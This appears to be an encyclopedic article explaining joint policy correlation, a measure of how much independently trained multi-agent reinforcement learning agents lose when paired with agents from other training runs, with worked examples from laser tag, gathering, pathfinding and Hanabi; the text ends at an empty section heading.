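# Joint policy correlation: measuring how far independently trained agents depend on their training partners

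## Independent learners and their training partners

Joint policy correlation estimates how much an agent's reward depends on the partners it trained with. It is used in multi-agent reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which several agents learn by trial and error in a shared environment. Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues at DeepMind introduced the measure in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2017). Researchers train the same set of agents several times, changing only the random numbers, then pair agents from different runs and measure how much less reward they earn than agents that trained together.

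### The basic terms in one small game

A game from the textbook *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Albrecht, Christianos and Schäfer, 2024) illustrates most of the vocabulary. Two players choose A or B at the same time. Both receive 10 points if their choices match and nothing otherwise.

A policy is the rule by which an agent chooses its actions from what it has observed. In this game there is nothing to observe beforehand, so a policy is simply a probability of choosing A. In a longer game the policy may draw on everything the agent has seen so far, and it is usually a neural network, whose numerical weights the training adjusts. An episode is one play of the game from start to finish, and the return is the total reward an agent collects in one episode. Here an episode lasts a single move and the return is 0 or 10. (Many algorithms train on a discounted return, in which later rewards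 count for less, but researchers often report the plain total because it is easier to read.)

Training starts from roughly random policies. The agents play many episodes and shift probability towards the actions that led to reward. The initial weights, the actions agents try out and some events in the game are random. The random seed is the number that starts the computer's random number generator, so it determines how all of these turn out. A run is one complete training of all the players together, and two runs that differ only in the seed repeat the same experiment with different random outcomes.

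Chance can determine which action the players settle on. Suppose player 2 currently chooses A with probability q. Player 1 then earns 10q points on average by choosing A and 10(1 − q) by choosing B. At q = 0.5, both options average 5 points. If a few chance episodes push q up to 0.6, A averages 6 points and B only 4, so player 1 leans towards A. That makes A more attractive to player 2, and soon both players choose A every time. With another seed, q may fall below 0.5 instead, and both players end up choosing B. Either way, the pair earns 10 points an episode.

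### Learning while the others learn

The players in this example are independent learners. Each learns from its own observations and rewards and treats the other agent as part of its environment, so it can use any single-agent learning method. Q-learning, a standard method, estimates the return from each action in each situation. After every step, it moves the estimate for the action just taken towards the reward received plus the estimated value of the new situation. In independent Q-learning, each agent keeps estimates only for its own actions, not for combinations of its own and its partner's actions.

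The partner's behaviour still has an effect, but a hidden one. Write T(s′ | s, a₁, a₂) for the probability, under the rules of the game, that situation s leads to situation s′ when the players take actions a₁ and a₂, and π₂(a₂ | s) for the probability that player 2 takes action a₂ in s. The environment that player 1 faces is then

P₁(s′ | s, a₁) = Σ π₂(a₂ | s) · T(s′ | s, a₁, a₂), summing over the actions a₂.

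Although the rules T stay fixed, player 2's policy π₂ changes as player 2 learns, so P₁ also changes throughout training. An estimate that was right a thousand episodes ago may now be wrong. The usual convergence proofs for single-agent methods no longer apply, because they assume a fixed environment. Albrecht and colleagues note that the known guarantees for multi-agent learning cover only restricted settings, some limited to two agents with two actions each.

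What an agent learns therefore depends on how its partner was behaving at the time. In the Stag Hunt, another textbook game, two hunters who both go for the stag get 4 points each. A hunter who goes for a hare gets 3 points if the other goes for the stag and 2 if the other also goes for a hare. A hunter who goes for the stag alone gets nothing. Early in training, when the partner still acts at random, the stag is worth 2 points on average and the hare 2.5. Each learner is right to shift towards the hare given how its partner is acting, but both end up with 2 points when they could have had 4 by hunting the stag together.

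Independent learning is crude, but it works well enough that researchers keep using it. The obvious alternative is a central learner, which takes in every agent's observations and picks an action for all of them at once. This avoids the moving environment, but the number of possible combinations of actions grows very fast, so three agents with six actions each already have 216. A central learner also needs a single reward to maximise and a line of communication to every agent, which a group of separate robots may not have. Albrecht and colleagues compared the two approaches on a grid where two agents had to gather two items, one of which took both agents to lift. Over 50 runs, the independent learners improved faster because each had only 6 actions to explore in any situation, while the central learner had 36. Both methods eventually learned the best joint policy.

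Other methods fall between these extremes. Some train on every agent's observations, but each finished policy acts only on its own agent's observations. Others share network weights between agents, so that one network controls all of them.

This last arrangement causes some confusion over the term "self-play". *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues, 2026) describes self-play as training in which agents play only with copies of themselves, and much of the later work does share weights in this way. *OvercookedV2* (Gessler, Ellis and colleagues, 2025) defines it more loosely, as training and evaluating agents together. Lanctot and colleagues gave each player a separate neural network and passed no gradients (the signals that adjust the weights) between them. This difference matters when comparing results. When players share weights, anything one learns is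 immediately available to the other, whereas players with separate networks must each learn their own part of a joint strategy, and those parts may not work with other partners.

### Kinds of games

In a shared-reward game, all players receive the same reward, as in the game of matching letters. In a zero-sum game, the players' rewards always add up to zero, so with two players, one's gain is the other's loss. Rock-paper-scissors is the standard example. In a mixed-motive game, the players' interests partly agree and partly conflict. The best-known example is the Prisoner's Dilemma, where each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but each loses 3 points if both defect and only 1 if both cooperate.

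A game is partially observable when no agent sees everything that matters. Each agent can then use the other agents' actions as information about what it doesn't see.

A best response is a policy that earns the most possible against given policies of the other players. Policies form a Nash equilibrium when each is a best response to all the others, so no player can gain by changing its policy alone. The matching game has three Nash equilibria. Both players can always choose A or both can always choose B, which earns 10 points either way, or each can toss a fair coin, which earns 5 on average. An equilibrium is a property of the whole set of policies, so knowing that a player's policy belongs to some equilibrium is no use without knowing which one its partner is playing.

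### Three games used as benchmarks

Much of the evidence on agents and unfamiliar partners comes from three shared-reward games, all partially observable.

*The Hanabi Challenge* (Bard, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) proposed the card game Hanabi as a test for AI. Two to five players work as a team to build five stacks of cards, one per colour, each running from 1 to 5. Each player sees everyone's cards except their own. On a turn, a player plays a card, discards one, or uses one of a limited supply of hints to point out all of a partner's cards of one colour or rank. The team scores a point for every card on a stack, up to 25, but three failed plays end the game with a score of zero.

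In Overcooked V2, cooks move around a small grid kitchen, combine ingredients into dishes and deliver them for a reward they all receive. Each cook sees only the nearby squares, and the current recipe may be visible to just one cook. Some kitchens deduct points for a wrong dish or for pressing a button that reveals the recipe, so a team's return can be negative.

*The Yōkai Learning Environment* (Ruhdorfer, Bortoletto and colleagues, 2025) adapts a card game into Yokai, in which players group face-down cards by colour. On each turn, a player looks at two cards in private, moves one card, and then reveals a hint card or places one on the table. Players can stop the game early, which earns far more points if the cards are already sorted but forfeits the win if they are not. With two players and nine cards, a team that uses every hint correctly and never stops early earns 4 points out of a theoretical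 maximum of 20.

The seats in Hanabi and Yokai are interchangeable, so one policy can fill them all. Overcooked V2 can put the cooks in different rooms with different jobs, so Chirra and colleagues used a separate policy for each role. Their agents are language models that write policies as computer programs.

### What a score with training partners leaves open

Suppose a researcher trains two agents on the matching game and reports an average return of 10, the maximum. A second run with a new seed also reaches 10. If the first pair settled on A and the second on B, then player 1 from the first run and player 2 from the second will earn nothing whenever they play together. The researcher could not have predicted this from the figures for either run.

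The matching game is an extreme case because the partner's choice is the only thing to learn. In a richer game, an agent learns about both the game and its partner. A Hanabi agent has to learn that a red 3 goes on a red 2 and that the only remaining copy of a card is worth keeping. It may also develop private signals with its training partner. *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity* (2023) gives the example of hinting "blue" to make the partner play the leftmost card. Both kinds of learning raise the score, so a high score with a training partner does not show whether the agent learned to play the game well or just to work with that partner.

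The gap between the two can be wide. Bard and colleagues found that learned Hanabi policies were extremely brittle when tested with new partners. Hu, Lerer and colleagues trained agents on a simpler game, in which two players try to pull the same lever (*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, 2020). These agents earned the full reward of 1.0 with their own partners and failed completely with agents from other runs.

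Researchers knew well before 2017 that independent learners could coordinate badly. In 1993, Ming Tan compared independent agents with agents that shared information. In 1998, Caroline Claus and Craig Boutilier showed that independent learners in small shared-reward games can settle on an inferior equilibrium. Laëtitia Matignon, Guillaume Laurent and Nadine Le Fort-Piat surveyed these coordination problems in 2012, for shared-reward games in which the players see the full state. These researchers mostly studied whether agents learning side by side would arrive at a good joint policy. The hunters in the Stag Hunt fail to do so, and the failure is visible in the run itself because they earn 2 points when they could have earned 4.

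Lanctot and colleagues instead asked whether a policy that does well with the partner from its own training run still does well with a different one. They treated the problem as a form of overfitting, in which an agent fits the other agents' policies too closely and does poorly with new ones, just as a model can fit its training data closely and do poorly on new data. They also extended the question from fully observable games with shared rewards to partially observable games in which the players compete.

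Researchers use joint policy correlation to separate skill at the game from adjustment to a partner. They keep the game, the learning algorithm and the amount of training the same, but replace the training partner with an agent from a run with a different seed. If the return drops, the cause therefore cannot be a partner trained by a worse method or for less time. In one simple game of laser tag, agents lost about a third of their reward with the new partners.

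## Building the matrix and computing the loss for two players

Lanctot and colleagues first define their measure for symmetric two-player games with no negative rewards. In a symmetric game, both players have the same actions and the same ways to earn reward. The calculation has five steps.

1. Train D runs of the same experiment, changing only the random seed. Each run produces one policy for player 1 and one for player 2.
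2. Pair every player-1 policy with every player-2 policy, including the one from its own run. D runs give D² pairings.
3. Let each pairing play 100 episodes.
4. Add the two players' returns in each episode and take the mean of the 100 sums. Enter it in a table, in the row for player 1's run and the column for player 2's run. This table is the joint policy correlation matrix, or JPC matrix.
5. Take the mean of the D entries on the diagonal, where both policies come from the same run, and call it D̄. Take the mean of the other D² − D entries and call it Ō. The proportional loss is then

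R₋ = (D̄ − Ō) / D̄.

The diagonal holds the returns of training partners, agents from the same run, and the other entries hold those of strangers, agents from different runs. A loss of 0 means agents earn as much with strangers as with training partners, and a loss of 1 means they earn nothing with strangers. The loss is negative if strangers do better. Because each entry is a sum, it does not show how the two players split the reward, which matters when their interests conflict.

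Five runs require 25 pairings and 2,500 episodes, which usually take little computation compared with training. Some evaluations are much larger. *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity* used 10,000 games for each of 900 pairings.

### Three games in a grid world

Lanctot and colleagues applied the measure to independent learners in three games. In laser tag, a player who hits the other twice with a light beam gets 1 point. The player who was hit loses no points but immediately moves to a spawn point, one of the squares where players enter the map. Gathering has no tagging, and players get 1 point for each apple they collect. The apples grow back at a fixed rate. In pathfind, each player has a destination, and both get 1 point when both have arrived. An episode lasts 1,000 steps.

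Each agent sees only part of the map, as a small colour image covering 17 squares ahead, 10 to either side and 2 behind. An agent can turn, step in any of four directions, stand still, fire the beam, or step forward and turn in a single action. Both players choose their actions at the same time, and the game carries them out in random order.

The learning algorithm was Reactor, which learns a policy together with estimates of each action's expected return. It also reuses stored experience, correcting for changes in the policy since that experience was recorded. The network was small, with three layers to process the image and a memory layer of 32 units that let the agent use what it had seen earlier. Lanctot and colleagues noticed similar effects with DQN, a version of Q-learning that uses a neural network, so the losses are probably not specific to Reactor. For DQN, however, they provide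 example videos but no figures.

### Laser tag on the smallest map

The smallest laser tag map, small2, is a room of 7 by 7 squares with a few walls in the middle and a spawn point in each corner. Five runs gave these mean returns:

| | Player 2 from run 0 | run 1 | run 2 | run 3 | run 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1 from run 0 | **30.7** | 30.9 | 23.9 | 3.7 | 9.2 |
| run 1 | 29.9 | **30.8** | 17.8 | 11.0 | 15.5 |
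| run 2 | 14.6 | 12.9 | **30.3** | 7.3 | 23.8 |
| run 3 | 27.3 | 31.7 | 27.6 | **30.6** | 26.2 |
| run 4 | 25.1 | 27.3 | 29.6 | 5.3 | **29.8** |

(The original figure lists the rows from run 4 down to run 0, so its training partners lie on the diagonal from bottom left to top right.)

The five entries in bold add up to 152.2, and the other twenty add up to 400.6. So

D̄ = 152.2 / 5 = 30.44

Ō = 400.6 / 20 = 20.03

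R₋ = (30.44 − 20.03) / 30.44 = 0.342.

Two training partners together scored a tag about every 33 steps, while two strangers needed about 50.

All five pairs of training partners earned about 30, but pairs of strangers earned between 3.7 and 31.7. Some strangers did as well as training partners. For example, agents from runs 0 and 1 earned about 30 whether they played with their own training partner or with an agent from the other run.

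Entries mirrored across the diagonal can also differ widely. Player 1 from run 0 and player 2 from run 3 earned 3.7, whereas player 1 from run 3 and player 2 from run 0 earned 27.3. Both entries involve runs 0 and 3, but they have no policy in common. Because each player has its own network, the two players in a run can learn different policies even though the rules are the same for both. The difference is clearest in run 3, where player 1 averaged 28.2 with partners from the other four runs, close to the 30.6 it earned with its training partner. Player 2 from run 3 averaged only 6.8 with partners from the other runs, and those four pairings account for 45% of the total shortfall on this map.

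If a single network plays both roles, entries (i, j) and (j, i) involve the same two networks with their roles swapped. In a symmetric game, those entries differ only by chance.

### What "correlation" means here

Lanctot and colleagues say the measure quantifies the "correlation effects" of policies that independent learners acquire. They also call the problem itself "joint policy correlation", so a paper may report that an algorithm "reduces JPC". "Correlation" here means the statistical dependence between two policies trained in the same run. The proportional loss is not a correlation coefficient, which would range from −1 to 1.

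Because training is partly random, a run works like a random draw of two policies, π₁ and π₂. Let P(π₁, π₂) be the probability of drawing that pair, and let P₁(π₁) and P₂(π₂) be the probabilities of drawing each policy when the other is ignored. If u(π₁, π₂) is the pair's expected summed return, the two means estimate

D̄: Σ P(π₁, π₂) · u(π₁, π₂)

Ō: Σ P₁(π₁) · P₂(π₂) · u(π₁, π₂),

summing over all possible pairs. Both averages use the same policies. The diagonal keeps together the policies that learned together, while the other entries combine policies from independent draws.

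This arrangement keeps differences in individual skill from affecting the comparison. Every policy appears once on the diagonal and D − 1 times off it, so it has the same weight in both means. If the return were just the sum of a contribution from each player, unaffected by the other player, D̄ and Ō would be equal however good or bad the individual policies were. They can differ only if the value of one policy depends on which policy it meets, and the loss is the share of the return that depends on having learned together.

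In the matching game, where two players earn 10 points for choosing the same letter, the link to ordinary correlation is exact. Write x = 1 for a player who always chooses A and x = −1 for one who always chooses B. The shared reward, counted once, is 5 + 5x₁x₂. The expected difference between training partners and strangers is therefore

5 · [E(x₁x₂) − E(x₁) · E(x₂)],

where E means the average over runs. The part in brackets is the covariance of the two players' choices, a standard measure of how far two quantities vary together. A correlation coefficient divides the covariance by the spread of each quantity. The proportional loss divides by the return of training partners instead.

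The loss can differ between games where the correlation coefficient between training partners' choices is the same. If half of the runs settle on A and half on B, agents from different runs match half the time and earn 5 points on average, so the loss is 0.5. If 80% of the runs settle on A and the rest on B, agents from different runs match 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²) and the loss falls to 0.32. The correlation coefficient is 1 in both cases, because training partners always match. If every run settles on A, the loss is 0, even though each agent would earn nothing with a partner who chose B.

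The loss can be zero either because the partner's behaviour does not affect the return or because it affects the return greatly but is the same in every run.

A convention is one of several equally good ways to coordinate, and it works only if all players follow it. Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues (2021), in *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination*, give the example of robots that avoid collisions by swerving left or right. Each pair of training partners agrees on a side, but robots from independent runs crash half the time. With k equally likely conventions and no reward for a mismatch, the expected loss is 1 − 1/k. In the lever game they describe, nine levers are worth 1 point each and a tenth is worth 0.9. Training partners settle on one of the nine better levers. If each of the nine is equally likely, players from independent runs match one time in nine, for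 a loss of 0.89.

### Self-play and cross-play scores

Later researchers used the same matrix but different terms. *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* (Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues, 2026) calls the mean of the diagonal the average self-play score and the mean of the other entries the average cross-play score. It scores a single pair of runs by averaging entries (i, j) and (j, i), so runs 0 and 3 on small2 would score 15.5. This hides the difference between the two entries, 3.7 and 27.3, but leaves the overall mean unchanged. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Evolving Games* (2025) uses the name "intra-algorithm cross-play" because the same algorithm produced both agents.

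The summary figure has changed too. Wolski and colleagues report the difference between the two scores, which they call the self-play–cross-play gap, instead of the proportional loss. On small2, the self-play score is 30.44 and the cross-play score is 20.03, so the gap is 10.41 points. Dividing the gap by the self-play score gives the proportional loss. Others focus on the cross-play score. Chirra and colleagues made it the main measure for their coding agents, with each policy playing in both positions, and used the self-play score only to check basic competence.

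*Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity* points out that when a single network plays both roles, an agent's training partner is the agent itself. Its self-play score is therefore the return it earns when paired with a copy of itself.

The matrix also lets us compare runs in pairs. *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) divides the sum of a pair's two stranger entries by the sum of its two training-partner entries, and uses this ratio to group agents that play well together. For runs 0 and 1 on small2, the ratio is (30.9 + 29.9) / (30.7 + 30.8) = 0.99, so those agents are nearly interchangeable. Runs 2 and 4 are also fairly compatible, with a ratio of 0.89, but the ratio for runs 0 and 3 is only 0.51.

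### Results on all five maps

Lanctot and colleagues report the following means for independent learners. The last column is calculated from the means.

| Game | Map | Size in squares | D̄ | Ō | D̄ − Ō | R₋ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laser tag | small2 | 7 × 7 | 30.44 | 20.03 | 10.41 | 0.342 |
| Laser tag | small3 | 14 × 7 | 23.06 | 9.06 | 14.00 | 0.607 |
| Laser tag | small4 | 20 × 12 | 20.15 | 5.71 | 14.44 | 0.717 |
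| Gathering | field | 42 × 21 | 147.34 | 146.89 | 0.45 | 0.003 |
| Pathfind | merge | 21 × 11 | 108.73 | 106.32 | 2.41 | 0.022 |

For small3, the published means give a loss of 0.607, but the published loss is 0.625. The conference proceedings and the longer technical report print the same two means and the same loss, so the mismatch did not arise between versions. Either one of the means is wrong or the loss is. The published improvement from the paper's remedy on this map is also calculated from 0.625, which suggests that the figure was not simply a misprint in one cell. The discrepancy is small, and small3 falls between the other two laser tag maps with either value.

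On small4, training partners scored a tag about every 50 steps, and agents from different runs scored one about every 175. Fewer pairs from different runs worked well together than on small2. The agents from runs 0 and 2 did, earning 18.5 and 18.2 in the two combinations. Player 1 from run 1 earned about 12 with player 2 from either run 0 or run 2. None of the other sixteen pairings across runs earned more than 8.2, and the agents from runs 0 and 4 earned 0.6 and 0.5 together.

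Gathering and pathfind show almost no loss. However, pathfind's mean return of 108.73 doesn't fit the published rule. Both players get 1 point when both arrive, and the episode then ends, so their returns could never sum to more than 2. The returns must have been counted some other way, which the paper does not explain. If the rewards were only multiplied by a constant, the proportional loss would stay the same.

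### Hidden information or larger maps

Lanctot and colleagues conclude that the problem becomes more severe as agents see less of their environment. The laser tag results fit this, since the loss is larger on maps where agents see a smaller share of the squares. An agent's field of view is 21 squares wide and 20 deep, so on the small maps the squares it misses are mostly behind it. Averaged over every position and all four directions, and ignoring walls that might block the view, an agent sees about 80% of small2, 70% of small3 and 57% of small4.

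Other things change as the view shrinks. Lanctot and colleagues mention both the shrinking view and the growing map when they discuss their results. In their drawings, the walls on small2 form a compact block in the middle, while those on the larger maps are scattered. Small2 and small3 have four spawn points each, and small4 has seven. On a larger map, players also have to travel further to find each other, and a habit of searching in the wrong place wastes more time even if nothing is hidden. Because the three maps differ in all these respects, comparing them cannot show which difference matters.

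Part of the apparent trend comes from expressing the loss as a ratio. Between small3 and small4, the gap grows only from 14.00 to 14.44 points, while the return of training partners falls from 23.06 to 20.15. That fall accounts for most of the increase in the proportional loss.

Hidden information does not cause a loss by itself. In the gathering field, an agent sees only about 28% of the map on average, less than on any laser tag map, yet the loss is 0.003. Limited sight can therefore at most worsen the loss in games where agents already depend on each other's habits. Researchers could test this by shrinking the field of view on one laser tag map, since Lanctot and colleagues used the same field of view throughout.

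### Why gathering and pathfind show no loss

Lanctot and colleagues suggest that these two games show no loss "presumably because coordination is not required and the policies are independent". This is plausible for gathering, since a player can collect apples without help and the apples are spread across a large, open field. But the players compete for the same apples. If one takes an apple that the other would have collected, the sum of their rewards stays the same, so the matrix would not show the change in who gets what.

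The explanation is less convincing for pathfind. Neither player earns anything until both have arrived, so each depends completely on the other finding the way. On the merge map, both players start at the left and finish at the right, and their routes join three times in a passage one square wide. If two players cannot stand on the same square, one has to go first each time.

Agents from different runs may get through the passage easily because both are travelling in the same direction and either can go first. An agent that moves forward whenever the next square is free needs no agreement with its partner. The agents may also follow a convention, such as player 1 always going first, that is the same in every run. The loss would be near zero in either case. Recording who goes first in each run would help to separate the two explanations. The same order in every run would point to a common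 convention, while an order that varied from episode to episode would suggest that each agent simply moves forward when the way is free.

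## Games with more than two players or unequal roles

The two-player JPC matrix sums both players' returns, which works when they have the same role and it does not matter who earned what. In an appendix, Lanctot and colleagues give a general definition that covers any number of players, equal or unequal roles, and negative as well as positive rewards.

### One table of returns for each player

Suppose researchers run training d times on a game with n players. Each run produces n policies, one for each player. A team can take each player's policy from any of the d runs, so there are dⁿ possible teams. Each player i has its own table, Uᵢ, which lists that player's mean return in every team.

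Lanctot and colleagues give an example with four players and five runs, numbered 0 to 4. The entry U₄[0][3][2][2] is the expected return of player 4 when player 1 comes from run 0, player 2 from run 3, and players 3 and 4 both from run 2. The same position in tables U₁, U₂ and U₃ gives the other three players' expected returns for that team. One set of episodes is enough to fill all four tables.

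In d of the teams, all players come from the same run, as in [2][2][2][2]. The mean of player i's returns in these teams is D̄ᵢ. The other dⁿ − d teams mix players from at least two runs, and the mean of player i's returns in them is Ōᵢ. Player i's loss is then

Rᵢ = (D̄ᵢ − Ōᵢ) / D̄ᵢ.

When roles are unequal, the losses can differ between players, and there is no obvious way to combine them. Lanctot and colleagues recommend listing them as a vector, (R₁, R₂, …, Rₙ).

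Combining all players' returns into one loss figure can obscure a large loss for one of them. In an invented example, a scout earns 8 points for exploring and 2 more if a carrier goes to the place the scout signals. The carrier earns 2 points for going there and nothing otherwise. There are two equally likely signalling codes, so agents trained separately understand each other half the time. The scout averages 10 points with its training partner and 9 with a separately trained one, a loss of 0.1. The carrier averages 2 and 1, a loss of 0.5. Adding the players' returns first gives 12 and 10, a loss of 0.167. This is an average of the two losses, weighted by each player's return with its training partner, so the scout's loss counts five times as much as the carrier's.

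The number of teams grows quickly with the number of players. Five runs give 25 teams with two players, 625 with four and almost 10 million with ten. When n is large, Lanctot and colleagues suggest estimating Ōᵢ from a random sample of mixed teams, with a sample size proportional to d. Which teams are sampled matters a good deal, because mixed teams differ.

### Most mixed teams still contain training partners

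With two players, a mixed team is always a pair of strangers. With more players, some members of a mixed team may have trained together. In U₄[0][3][2][2], for example, players 3 and 4 are training partners. Five runs and four players give 625 teams, of which 5 come from a single run and 620 are mixed. The mixed teams divide as follows:

| Make-up of the team | Calculation | Teams | Share of mixed teams |
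|---|---|---|---|
| Three from one run, one from another | 5 runs for the three × 4 for the other player × 4 seats for that player | 80 | 12.9% |
| Two from one run, two from another | 10 pairs of runs × 6 seatings | 60 | 9.7% |
| Two from one run, two from two other runs | 5 runs for the pair × 6 choices of the other two runs × 12 seatings | 360 | 58.1% |
| Four different runs | 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 | 120 | 19.4% |

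Four in five mixed teams therefore include at least two players who trained together. If training partners work well together, including them raises Ōᵢ and lowers the loss.

To see by how much, take a game with two equally likely conventions. The team earns 1 if all four players follow the same convention and 0 otherwise. Players from the same run always agree, so only the number of different runs in the team matters. Two runs agree with probability 1/2, three with probability 1/4 and four with probability 1/8. The expected total over the 620 mixed teams is

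80 × 1/2 + 60 × 1/2 + 360 × 1/4 + 120 × 1/8 = 40 + 30 + 90 + 15 = 175.

The mean is 175 / 620 = 0.282. Training partners always earn 1, so the loss is 0.718.

### Teams in which every player comes from a different run

Later work on shared-reward games uses a stricter comparison. In the procedure Treutlein and colleagues describe, each player separately trains a full team with the agreed algorithm and keeps one agent from it. The kept agents then play together, so no two of them have trained together.

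*High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs* (Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues, 2025) gives a formula for the same idea. (A Dec-POMDP is a partially observable game with a shared reward.) For n players, the formula takes n runs and averages the team's return over every way of assigning them to the seats. With more than n runs, it also averages over every choice of n runs. A total of m runs gives m! / (m − n)! teams, so five runs and four players give the 120 teams in the last row of the table. Chirra and colleagues use the same definition.

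In the game with two conventions, these teams earn 1/8 on average, so the expected loss is 1 − 1/8 = 0.875. The 2017 definition gives an expected loss of 0.718 for the same agents. In a single set of five runs, the stricter loss is 0, 0.8 or 1, depending on how many runs settle on each convention. With two players, both definitions select the same teams, so they can differ only in games with three or more players.

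The 2017 definition has a further drawback with three or more players, because its expected loss depends on the number of runs. With only two runs, every mixed team of four has either three players from one run or two from each, and the expected loss in this game is 0.5. It rises to 0.718 with five runs, 0.797 with ten and 0.837 with twenty. It approaches 0.875 as the number of runs grows, because teams whose players all come from different runs make up a growing share of the total. Two research groups could therefore train the same algorithm on the same game and expect different losses just because one used more runs. The stricter loss has the same expected value for any number of runs, but it requires at least as many runs as there are players.

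### Reporting the loss by make-up

Bard and colleagues recommend another kind of team for testing an agent with unfamiliar partners in Hanabi. The agent under test takes one seat, and copies of one other agent fill the rest. They reason that a team with several different strangers might fail because the strangers do not understand each other, rather than because of the agent under test. In four-player games, this corresponds to the first row of the table, with three players from one run and one from another. They tried such teams with their ten best independently trained agents and one agent trained by a second method. Scores fell sharply once a team contained two different agents.

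Each kind of team answers a practical question of its own. Three from one run and one from another shows whether a newcomer can join an established team. Four different runs show whether complete strangers can form a team. It might seem that the second is always harder, but that depends on the game. Suppose that only three of the four players have to follow the same convention for the team to earn 1. The expected losses are then quite different:

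| Make-up of the team | All four must agree | Three of four must agree |
|---|---|---|
| Three and one | 0.5 | 0 |
| Two and two | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Two and two singles | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Four different runs | 0.875 | 0.375 |
| All 620 mixed teams | 0.718 | 0.266 |

In the second game, a newcomer does no harm because the other three players already agree. Two pairs do worst because they deadlock whenever their conventions differ. Four strangers do better than two pairs because they often form a majority of three by chance. Neither the overall figure of 0.266 nor the stricter figure of 0.375 shows these differences.

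Researchers should therefore report the loss for each team composition separately, along with the number of training runs. This requires no extra training. With four players and five runs, evaluating every team for 100 episodes takes 62,500 episodes. If that is too many, sampling each composition separately is better than drawing from all 620 mixed teams at once, because five random draws have about a one-in-three chance of missing every team whose players come from four different runs.

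A sample can also be balanced to give every policy equal weight. Starting from the team [0][1][2][3], repeatedly adding 1 to every run number, and going back to 0 after 4, gives [1][2][3][4], [2][3][4][0], [3][4][0][1] and [4][0][1][2]. In these five teams, all four players come from different runs and each of the 20 policies appears exactly once, as it does in the five teams of training partners. A policy that is simply weak therefore lowers both means equally. Other starting teams give further sets of five, up to all 120.

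### Finding the role that matters

In a shared-reward game, all players receive the same return, so their tables and losses are identical. The loss vector therefore cannot show which role is hardest to fill with an agent from a different training run.

Suppose one player signals to three receivers, and the whole team earns a point for each receiver who reads the signal correctly. There are again two equally likely codes. Training partners earn 3 points. Replacing one receiver with a stranger lowers the score by 0.5 points on average, a proportional loss of 0.167. Replacing the signaller can lose all three points and lowers the score by 1.5 on average, a proportional loss of 0.5. Yet the vector for all 620 mixed teams has the same value for every player: (0.403, 0.403, 0.403, 0.403).

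The teams with three players from one run and one from another can be grouped by the role of the player from the other run. With five runs, there are 20 such teams for each of the four roles. Averaging each group separately shows how much the team loses when a player from another run takes over that role. This is impossible with two players, because any mixed pair can be seen either as a team with a new player 1 or as a team with a new player 2.

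When players have separate rewards, the same groups show whose return falls. Player 4 is the newcomer in 20 of these 80 teams and one of the three players trained together in the other 60. Comparing its mean return in these two cases, rather than averaging over all 80 teams, shows whether it does worse as the newcomer.

### Hanabi with two to five players

Forkel and colleagues report scores for independent PPO in Hanabi with two, three, four and five players. PPO, or proximal policy optimisation, is a standard method that adjusts a policy in small steps towards actions that earned more reward than expected. The agents learned independently, although a single network with a memory played every seat.

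The scores below come from runs with an entropy coefficient of 0.01. This coefficient sets how strongly training rewards random action choices. A value of 0.01 is low for this paper, whose main finding is that much higher values can nearly close the gap. After training, each agent always took its policy's most probable action. The maximum score is 25. The last column is calculated from the two scores.

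| Players | Runs | Score with training partners | Score with strangers | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 24.51 | 15.45 | 0.370 |
| 3 | 4 | 24.76 | 3.57 | 0.856 |
| 4 | 4 | 24.59 | 0.31 | 0.987 |
| 5 | 5 | 24.09 | 0.32 | 0.987 |

These scores with strangers all use the stricter definition, in which every player comes from a different run. For three or more players, the losses therefore cannot be compared with losses calculated by the 2017 definition. Forkel and colleagues do not report scores for teams in which only some players trained together, so the 2017 figure cannot be calculated from their results.

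Agents score nearly perfectly with their training partners in all four versions of Hanabi, but the loss rises more steeply than would be expected from the number of strangers alone. In a game with two conventions where everyone must agree, a loss of 0.37 with two players implies that about three quarters of runs favour one convention. The expected loss would then be 0.56 with three players and 0.67 with four, well below the 0.856 and 0.987 in Hanabi.

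One likely reason is the scoring. A third failed play wipes out the team's points, so a score near zero means that the players nearly always lost the game before finishing, though they may have placed many cards first. Bard and colleagues note that a 2018 Hanabi competition gave failed teams credit for the cards they had placed. They expected this difference to matter little for training partners, who rarely misread each other, but their experiments suggested that it matters considerably for strangers. Reporting the number of cards placed before the third mistake would show how much of the loss comes from this rule.

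The number of players also changes the game. Forkel and colleagues trained new agents for each version, and those agents may have developed different kinds of signals. The four losses therefore do not show how the same agents would perform with more strangers on their team. Scores for four-player teams with one, two and three strangers would be better evidence of this.

The two-player loss is the least certain of the four. Forkel and colleagues trained another four runs with the same network type and entropy coefficient, which scored 24.18 with training partners and 22.78 with agents from other runs, a loss of only 0.058. The original loss was 0.370. The difference comes from the set of runs rather than from too few test games, since Chirra and colleagues retested the original two-player agents and obtained 24.53 and 15.63, almost the same as before. Both losses are far below the loss with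 three players.

The four- and five-player scores rest on less evidence than the number of teams suggests. Four runs with four players make 24 teams, but because one network can play every seat, all 24 are the same four networks in different seats. The five-player score comes from the same five networks in 120 seatings. The published standard error of 0.02 for four players therefore measures variation between seatings, not between sets of runs. More runs are hard to collect because training is slow. On one graphics processor, a single run took more than 40 hours with two players and more than 100 with five.

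Chirra and colleagues also list scores for independent PPO ("IPPO") with three to five players, and these show almost no loss. With three players, for example, the scores are 24.66 and 24.59. The IPPO scores closely match those from the runs that Forkel and colleagues trained with higher entropy coefficients, so they do not contradict the scores in the table above.

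## Error bars and ratios that mislead

Forkel and colleagues trained two sets of two-player Hanabi runs with the same settings, and the sets averaged 15.45 and 22.78 with strangers. A standard error estimates how far a mean would typically move if researchers repeated the whole experiment. The published standard error for 15.45 was 1.89, so the other mean lies almost four standard errors away, which should very rarely happen by chance. That standard error was probably too small, which is a likely result of the usual way of calculating it.

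### Twenty entries from five runs

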